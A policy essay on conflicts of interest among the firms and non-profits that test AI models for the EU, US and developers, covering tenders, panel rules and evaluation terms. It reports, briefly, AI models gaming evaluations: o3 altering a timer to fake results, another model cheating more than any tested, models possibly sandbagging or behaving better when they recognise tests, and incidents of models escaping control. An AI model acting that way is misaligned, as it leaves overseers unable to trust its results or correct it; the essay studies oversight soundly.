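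The groups had a precedent from 2020, when the previous Ombudsman examined the Commission's decision to hire the investment company BlackRock to study environmental and social rules for banks. Keating reported in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman ruled the Commission had failed to consider BlackRock's conflicts of interest adequately. That ruling concerned the Commission's checks, and a similar one about the code would not establish whether the consultants' work was biased.

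The public replies did not address the main allegation, that the Commission's own contractors had conflicts of interest. The Commission instead denied that technology companies had enjoyed better access to the drafting than other participants. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the groups' claim that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. Kroet's article contains no reply from the three contractors.

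The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Even a quick decision would probably have come too late to affect the drafting, because the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about five weeks after the groups' announcement. A check for conflicts of interest can protect a short project only if it happens before the client signs the contract.

Competition for the contract would not necessarily have solved the problem, since a firm with a commercial interest can afford to charge less. If the work costs any firm €500,000, an independent firm has to charge at least that much to break even. A firm that expects to gain €200,000 of other business, through what it learns and whom it meets, can charge €300,000.

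If quality counts for 70% of the score and price for 30%, and the cheapest bid gets full marks for price, the independent firm's higher price lowers its total score by 12 points. To win, its proposal would have to score more than 17 points higher on quality, before weighting. These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Wavestone or Intellera bid low.

### Whether the consultants changed the code

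Nobody appears to have shown that the Commission's contractors weakened the code. Critics of the code had evidence that it became weaker during drafting, but they blamed other people.

In an April 2025 report, the two campaign groups wrote that large technology companies had weakened the rules through privileged access. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises their evidence. The Commission held separate workshops for model developers, and nearly half of the organisations it invited were American companies. About 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses had more limited opportunities to take part and learned little about what happened in those workshops. Google, however, had complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because the developers were a small minority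 overall but also had their own meetings.

Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested that the third draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. This is good evidence that the text changed, but not of who wanted the change. The American government also applied pressure through its mission to the EU, which sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

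Because so many people were pushing for weaker rules, a weaker draft is poor evidence that the consultants were responsible. To show their influence, a researcher would need the participants' original comments, any summaries the consultants wrote, and the drafts that followed. If an objection appeared in many comments but not in the summaries, the omission would be suspicious, though it could also result from ordinary editing.

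It is also unclear whether the alleged interests would have led the consultancies to favor lighter or stricter rules. Lighter rules might have made AI products cheaper to sell, which would benefit a Microsoft partner. But consultancies also earn money by helping clients comply with complicated rules, so they could have gained from a longer and stricter code.

### Six lots for enforcing the AI Act

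The European Commission's second purchase was technical help with enforcement, for which it issued a €9.08 million tender. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, which the Commission could award to different contractors.

| Lot | Subject | Example of the concern or product | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A model helps someone make a weapon | €1.8 million |
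| 2 | Cyber offence | A model finds security holes or writes hacking tools | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | A model deceives people or acts outside their control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | A model persuades people to do something harmful | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Widespread use of a model leads to discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | Software for testing models that carry out tasks on their own | €1.08 million |

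Contractors on the first five lots have similar tasks. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much ability would be too much. For example, a workshop on biological weapons might identify a laboratory step that stops most beginners, and set a threshold for how much a model may raise a beginner's chance of completing it.

The contractors then write new tests for the dangers they have identified and adapt existing public tests. They also design a standard procedure and report template, and regularly brief the AI Office on new models and incidents. When the AI Office asks, they do more complex work, such as studying how much a model helps people do something harmful, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

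The new tests will be private to the Commission. This stops developers from training their models on the questions, which would raise scores without making the models safer. But it prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests. The same team will help set the threshold, write the test and perhaps run it, so a mistake in the threshold could carry through the later steps.

The tender's reference number contains "OP", the Commission's abbreviation for an open procedure, in which any qualified organisation may bid. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and the Digital Europe Programme provided the money, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The winners that have announced their contracts did not say how many rivals bid or how much weight the Commission gave to price, so their announcements don't show whether the competition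 was as strong as the British one, which had 18 bidders, or whether some lots attracted only one bid.

### The winners

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won Lot 1. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names its partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, the French non-profit that the UK institute paid to review its methods. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI will help work out how people might misuse a model, Nemesys Insights will supply knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp will build evaluations. The work will take three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will red-team for harmful manipulation.

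SecureBio (2026) describes the contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre. Part of SecureBio's job is to fit existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system. This is convenient for the Commission, which gets a finished test from the people who know it best. However, SecureBio has an interest in its own test becoming the standard, so the AI Office would do well to ask someone else which existing tests to include.

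Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028.

Technopolis says the project builds on its earlier work helping the AI Office prepare the code of practice. Kroet did not list Technopolis among the three contractors in the complaint, so it may have worked as a subcontractor or under a separate agreement. That experience should help Technopolis design tests that fit the code, and it probably also helped the firm write a strong bid.

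But a firm that helped prepare a set of rules may be slow to notice a risk the rules omit, or reluctant to point it out. This is a practical concern because the third draft changed its treatment of fundamental rights, and the sociotechnical risks Technopolis will now study include discrimination and other threats to those rights. No public evidence links Technopolis to that change.

### How rivals become partners

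FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI could have bid for Lot 1 separately. However, the lot required risk modelling, biology, software and red-teaming, and few specialist organisations have staff for all four. Small organisations may also lack the experience with large public contracts that buyers look for. An established consultancy can have that experience but lack the specialist knowledge.

Suppose each of the three would have had a 5% chance of winning a €1.8 million contract alone and a 50% chance with the others. Each could then expect an average of €90,000 from bidding alone, or €300,000 from an equal share of a joint bid. All three would be better off as partners, and the Commission would probably get a more complete assessment, since a biologist can tell a software engineer that a test measures the wrong laboratory skill before the mistake reaches the client.

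When rival consultants become partners, they have less reason to tell the Commission about each other's omissions. In the models of competing advisors, a rival exposes an omission because it gains by doing so. A partner that publicly criticises a joint report damages its own reputation and its chance of further work. Partners may still argue in private, but the Commission sees only the version they agree on.

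The six lots don't restore the lost competition, because each covers a different subject. If the AI Office doubts the Lot 1 team's conclusion about biological weapons, the cyber team is unlikely to be able to check it. Another specialist could, but six of the organisations with relevant skills are already in the consortium, and few others have them.

The same organisations also advise other governments, which can make two opinions look more independent than they are. Suppose the Commission and the American centre each produce an assessment of the same model with a typical error of *s*. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the average of the two assessments has a typical error of:

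*s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If two assessments each have a typical error of *s* and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts the typical error to 0.71*s*. If both governments relied largely on the same virology test, the correlation between their errors, *r*, might be 0.8, and the average would have a typical error of 0.95*s*, hardly better than a single assessment. Officials in Brussels and Washington could take their agreement as confirmation even though both assessments shared the same flaw from the test.

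The Commission could keep some independent checking without breaking up consortia. It could require partners to record disagreements, as American intelligence agencies do in their joint estimates. It could also pay a losing bidder to repeat a sample of the tests. Setting aside 5% of the Lot 1 budget would provide €90,000, enough for about 90 days of work at an assumed €1,000 a day. A losing bidder would have the skills to find mistakes and a reason to look hard for them. It might also exaggerate them, so the AI Office would need to see the test results as well as the criticism.

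### Independence rules for the scientific panel

The Commission also gets advice on the same subjects from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, help develop evaluations, and advise on which models need the strictest rules. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that applications opened in June 2025 and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026.

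The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than the clause in the tender for the code consultants. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term. This rule would almost certainly have excluded a person with Wavestone's relationship to Microsoft.

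According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an October 2024 draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers. The stricter rule might have excluded most people who knew enough to be useful. Under a broad definition, a university researcher could have a conflict if their department had ever taken a company's grant.

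The final rule covers every provider of an AI system, so a professor with a small contract from a start-up that sells scheduling software could be ineligible. But the rule on contracts does not mention shares or past employment, so someone who left an AI company a month before applying could pass it. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether it bars every contract with a provider or only those "which could affect" the expert's independence.

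Applicants had to disclose many interests that the ban does not cover. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required them to list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work from the previous five years; seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies; and research funding, including money that went to their institutions. They also had to declare current investments above a set value and relevant interests of their partners, parents and children.

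On the form, an interest counts as a conflict if people could reasonably think it compromises the applicant's independence, even if it doesn't. The Commission publishes panel members' declarations, so critics can check for connections without relying on a campaign group to uncover them.

Neither the ban nor the form prevents members from working for the Commission's own contractors. The Commission lists as members Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung, who has led policy research at GovAI. FAR.AI and GovAI are not AI companies under the rule, and both men have expertise the panel needs.

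A conflict of interest would arise if the AI Office asked either man to judge the tests that the Lot 1 consortium produces. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, and it could assign them to any of the other 58 members. There is no sign that either man has reviewed his own organisation's work for the panel.

The voting rules also limit what one biased member can do. The panel needs a simple majority (31 of its 60 members) to issue a formal warning about a model. A member who is leading a task and wants the Commission to demand information from a developer needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members). Voting protects less against a bias that most members share. For example, experts who build evaluations for a living may all overrate what evaluations can show.

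The Commission pays panel members who lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office has requested, whatever they conclude, but does not promise to pay for warnings they prepare on their own initiative. This gives members a financial reason to answer the Commission's questions but not to raise dangers it has not asked about. The effect may be small, since most members have other jobs and some will value the public credit for a timely warning. The panel has also worked on urgent problems, holding a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which models escaped human control.

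### Evaluations under Article 92

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has from the developer is not enough to show whether the developer has complied with the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. An evaluator working for the Commission therefore depends much less on the developer's goodwill than one working for the UK institute.

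The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation on its behalf. The Act requires them to meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from AI providers. Separate rules apply to evaluators whom providers hire.

Before appointing a panel member as an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would bias the member's current work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work. The regulation does not require the Commission to consider whether the panel work would bias the evaluation, which may matter more. A member who had publicly taken a position on whether a model was dangerous could be reluctant to report test results that contradicted it.

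It is less clear how Article 92's independence test applies to the winners of the tender. The tender notice cites Article 92 as one reason for needing contractors, and their work is to include red-teaming and studies with human participants. But the notice describes this work as "technical assistance" and does not mention appointing the contractors as independent experts. A contractor that only supplies an evaluation for the AI Office's staff to run could fall outside the independence test, even though its choice of questions might affect the result as much as the staff's work does.

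The contractors probably faced a general rule on conflicts of interest when they bid, since another 2025 tender from the same Commission department, for two chatbots that explain EU law, included a declaration about conflicting interests. Bidders assess themselves in such a declaration, and the Commission then has to decide whether a tie matters. The panel's test is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a person has a contract with an AI provider.

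Applying the panel's test to every contractor could exclude the most experienced bidders, because evaluators often gain their experience by testing models for the companies that make them. The work could then go to consultancies that know more about procurement than about AI. A narrower rule could bar a contractor only from evaluating models whose developers had paid it in the past two years. The Commission could enforce such a rule only if contractors disclosed their customers, as panel members must disclose their employers.

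## The US testing centre and its outside partners

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, selected Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly provides training data for AI models, as an outside evaluator. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as the first third party authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. A ban on testing a recent customer's models would have restricted Scale's work as an evaluator.

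### An agreement without a fee

Scale AI and the institute agreed to design evaluations together in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer a model. Scale said in its announcement that they could test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with safety institutes in the United States and abroad. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing facilities, which were unlikely to keep up with demand.

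Because sharing was optional, a developer could keep a bad result from the institute. Officials could infer a bad result from an unshared one only if they knew which developers had tested. Scale could at least tell them how many models it had tested, so they would know how many results were missing, but its announcement doesn't mention such an arrangement.

The institute signed a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale rather than hiring it under an ordinary contract. Such agreements let a government laboratory and a company do research together. Federal law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and services but not to pay the company, so Scale should have received no government fee for its share of the work. The announcement does not say whether developers would pay Scale for the tests.

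A laboratory can sign such an agreement without inviting bids, and no open competition seems to have preceded this one. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the idea came from the company's contact with the institute in the institute's early days. The Defense Department had also given Scale a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test language models. Other evaluators could have proposed their own agreements, but only if they could afford to work without a fee.

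Scale still had reasons to please the government. Being the first authorised evaluator brought it recognition, and a successful unpaid project could lead to paid ones. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build similar tests in any other field officials cared about.

Scale also has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to the developers it assesses. Concern about Meta grew much larger in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta's competitors might now hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model, whether or not Scale would treat it fairly.

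Meta bought this stake four months after the institute signed the agreement, so a conflict check at signing could not have revealed it. In a partnership that lasts years, the centre would need to repeat the check whenever a partner's ownership changes.

### DualChem

The partnership published its first benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, on 28 October 2026, about twenty months after the agreement. The benchmark covers chemistry. Fenkell says the government chose that subject when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

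The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on tasks such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each question is "dual-use", meaning its answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), experts from the centre and elsewhere in government advised on its scope and question categories. Madhu Sehwag led the research at Scale, which tested more than 30 leading models.

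| Who answered | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|
| People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry | 32% |
| People with that degree, helped by an AI model | 48% |
| The average model alone | 50% |
| The best models alone | 67% |

AI help raised the graduates' score by half. If they answered questions as hard as those the models answered, they did no better with help than an average model does alone. They may have used a weaker model or rejected some correct answers. To judge the size of the gain, an official would need to know how many people took part, which model they used, and whether those without AI could search the internet. Sehwag's summary omits these details and refers readers to Scale's research paper.

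The models' scores are easier to interpret. With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction. The best models' lead over the average is therefore real, but a gap of two or three points between two models may be due to chance.

Scale also examined whether models refuse dangerous requests. The models often recognised that a question was dual-use but answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with those of experts.

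Weak agreement with experts is a clear fault, but answering most of the questions may not be. Scale wrote them to be ambiguous, and most people who ask how to purify a compound have an honest reason. If one asker in 10,000 meant harm, a model that refused everyone would obstruct 9,999 people to stop one. Whether refusing everyone is worthwhile depends on how much harm that person could cause, which the benchmark does not measure. Sehwag accepts that safeguards must be balanced against useful chemistry.

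Scale keeps the questions private for the same reason the European Commission does, to stop developers from training their models on them. But Scale also sells training data, so this protection depends on Scale keeping the questions away from its own commercial staff.

Sehwag concludes that independent assessments can help policymakers and procurement teams. That may well be true, but companies that sell assessments have no reason to dispute it.

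### SecureBio's award

The centre made an award to SecureBio for biology before the non-profit joined the European Commission's consortium. Awards normally bring money, so SecureBio probably has a more direct financial interest than Scale in keeping the centre satisfied.

As with the Commission's lots, each partner covers a different subject, so the centre gets no second opinion on either subject. Scale and SecureBio also work together, and jointly produced *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Working together gives them less reason to criticise each other's tests in public.

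### A $10 million budget and no permanent director

The centre has little money for second opinions. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report published by ABC News. The eleven British contracts compared earlier were worth £14.3 million over two years, which at $1.30 to the pound is more than nine-tenths of the American centre's budget for the same period. A centre with so little money has good reason to choose partners who can work for free, which favours large companies with other sources of income over small independent evaluators.

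The centre also lacks a permanent leader. AP reports that a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has also served as its acting director.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs. Six months earlier, Commerce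 Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November 2026, two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because officials are more likely to read advice from people who work near them, but those people also know better what the officials hope to hear. Prendergast's workers slant their reports when they have this kind of knowledge.

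So far, nobody has identified a finding that the White House changed, and the centre's budget has not visibly grown. The rapid turnover of directors may matter more than the reporting line, because a director who can lose the job within days has a strong reason to find out what superiors want before delivering bad news. A fixed term of several years would give the director more protection, wherever in the government the centre sits.

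### What the centre stopped publishing

The centre seems to have paused only its public reports on its reviews of AI models, although AP reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause on 9 June 2026. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, administration officials told the centre to pause these reports while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, so the centre's senior staff may soon report to someone who ordered the pause.

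About six weeks later, in late July, the British institute, AISI, published a preliminary assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and the American centre carried out the assessment together and concluded that K3 trailed the leading closed American models. The pause may not have covered joint work, the White House may have made an exception, or AISI may have been free to publish on its own website.

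Other evaluation work continued in public. On 27 July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the centre's parent body was launching a programme to grade models with exclusive data. Scale published DualChem three months later. The public therefore still hears about some of the centre's work, but more often when a partner chooses to publish it.

The K3 assessment is the kind of finding one would expect to see if the White House allowed only welcome findings to be published. It is hard to establish that pattern from so few cases. In late 2024, under President Biden, the American and British institutes jointly published evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two later American reports that Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited in defence of the centre were both about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Comparing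 everything the centre has finished since June 2026 with what it has published would be a stronger test, but only people inside the government can do that.

Members of Congress also objected earlier than AP's account suggests. AP dates their questions to August, but Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd agreed that the government had to protect critical systems, and asked it to let the centre publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing them would help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

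Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But the centre could often publish a model's score and the uncertainty around it while withholding the method. If it publishes nothing, outside researchers cannot find its mistakes, and officials who ignore a warning are less likely to have to explain themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

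The order that prompted the pause, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, deals mainly with the danger that advanced models will help people break into computer systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it a marked change from the president's largely hands-off approach, but points out that it encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access. The order also states that it is not meant to create a licensing system.

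The Office of Senator Budd and Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of models' cyber skills.
2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
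3. The NSA director makes the final decision on whether a particular model has reached that threshold.
4. The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The Commerce Department's centre has no leading role in these steps. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Two teams testing the same model could have provided a useful check on each other, but only if somebody compared their results. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a dispute over who should do the reviews, but described no plan to compare the results.

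The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. If the classified tests left out an important kind of attack, a model that excels at it could fall below the threshold, and the government would then never ask for early access. The NSA director would see nothing wrong, because the result would be correct by the director's own standard.

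The director also controls who sees the assessments, and so who could find such an omission, though an attack might reveal it later. The opposite error, setting the threshold too low, would delay some harmless releases, and no one could show that the delay was unnecessary.

The NSA also has its own interests. It spies on foreign computer networks in addition to protecting American ones, so it may want early access to capable models for reasons unrelated to their safety, which would favour a low threshold. But developers take part voluntarily and could withdraw if the agency covered too many models, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, and a secret threshold prevents outsiders from judging.

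Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training on them and foreign governments from learning which attacks worry the NSA most. The administration could keep both advantages while explaining how the process works, but it has been reluctant to do so. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

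The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that wants early access has little to rely on except the goodwill of the officials who decide. The federation proposes that NIST consult the two security agencies and then publish criteria based on what each partner does.

### Using federally funded research centres

The federation suggests separating the NSA's roles by using outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which non-profits and universities run mainly for a sponsoring government agency. It names four: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would review the evidence on a model, but federal agencies would still make the final decision.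 The government already uses a similar procedure to approve cloud computing services.

The centres' main attraction is that their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money and gain nothing if a particular model is not designated. The federation's separate proposal for an audit clearinghouse also addresses assessors' dependence on developers. Scale could not offer the same independence because it has data customers and a large shareholder.

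The centres would be much less independent of the government. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor in that position would have to tell its sponsor if the sponsor's own tests were faulty. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the security agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would certainly help them start quickly, but they are also a reason to expect the centres' criticism to be mild.

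The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources. It considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But they may not have staff to spare, and the 30-day limit leaves little time. By the British institute's estimates, automated tests and manual follow-up can take four weeks together. If the government's own testers needed that long, an assessor who started after them would have two days left.

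The assessor could avoid most of this delay by working alongside the government's testers or by examining the classified tests before any model arrives. Examining the tests early would also address the federation's objection more directly, because a missing type of attack is a fault in the test, not in how someone runs it on a particular model.

The loss of variety may be the more serious problem. Federal rules generally stop these centres from bidding against private companies for government work, so they have little need to promise more than they can do. But there are few of them, they have long ties to the same department, and their staff have passed the same security checks. If they share the NSA's blind spots, their agreement with its results would be weak evidence that the results are right, just as agreement between two governments would be if both relied on the same virology test.

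To benefit from a second assessment, the government would have to let the centre write some of its own tests. It could also choose among the four at random for each model, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, excluding any that the NSA sponsors. And it could give security clearance to a few people from outside defence, such as academics or staff of independent evaluators, so that they could check a sample of the results.

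## Evaluators chosen by the companies they test

AI companies also arrange outside assessments of their own models. Governments use the results, though the officials who read them usually had no say in the terms of the tests. METR tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of AI. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

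The company that made the model controls most of those terms. It chooses the evaluator, the length of the test and the information it shares, and it may be able to stop publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had no more access than any customer. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts with no standard terms. Some companies' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, did not name the evaluators. Some evaluators charge the company a fee, and others refuse one.

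### METR's test of o3 in 2025

In April 2025 METR published an assessment of o3, a new OpenAI model. It estimated o3's "time horizon" at about an hour and a half, meaning that o3 could complete half the time a task that would take a person that long.

METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the code seemed almost instant. With so few attempts, the true rate of cheating on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

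METR tested earlier versions of o3 than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. The work took 15 days, according to OpenAI. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's warning that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability. METR added that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. OpenAI wrote in its summary that detecting sandbagging reliably would probably require analyzing a model's internal reasoning.

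Nothing suggests that METR softened its findings, and it told readers about the gaps. But another evaluator working on the same terms would have had the same gaps, so more competition among evaluators would not have helped a government find out whether o3 was hiding an ability.

### Terms in 2026

By June 2026 OpenAI was sharing more. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards (METR, 2026).

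The extra access didn't produce a clear result, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400, when METR left out the attempts in which Sol cheated, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the lowest figure and truthfully said that it was following its usual method.

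METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR was free to publish only what it could support with public information. Such terms let a company block more of a report when the evaluator relies more on privileged access. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

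Sato, who works at METR, described what a similar review removed from an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5 in August 2025. The cuts included details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the missing text.

METR does criticise the companies it works with. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found weak reasoning in several places and worried that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. It also identified minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

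Anthropic kept working with METR. For METR's May review of a different risk report, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also tested another Claude model before the model's release in September. METR evidently kept its access despite its criticism, but it had endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion. Nobody knows how a company would treat an evaluator that rejected its main conclusion.

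### How long evaluators get

Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The table gives some of the testing periods that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
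| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted four weeks, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The list shows that government testers can get as little time as private ones. It can't establish how long tests typically last, because it includes only tests with published lengths, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked it.

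An evaluator can refuse to give a hurried opinion. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the model's release. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule. Apollo kept to its standards, but governments learned nothing from Apollo about whether the model was safe.

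The developers' release dates set these deadlines, but competition could make them harder for evaluators to resist. An evaluator that insists on four weeks might lose the work to one that accepts a week. There is no public evidence that a company has replaced an evaluator for this reason.

### Dependence on fees and dependence on access

METR takes no payment for its assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and refuses any that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for evaluations but also uses in its other research and engineering. It has plenty of other support, including about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

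Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, and says it generally asks for a market fee. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but they can't stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract.

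An evaluator that refuses fees no longer has that hope, but it still needs access to the companies' models. A donor can replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can give an evaluator an unreleased OpenAI model. If the evaluator loses access, its work becomes much less interesting to donors and governments.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. Without a developer's help, METR can test a closed model only after its release.

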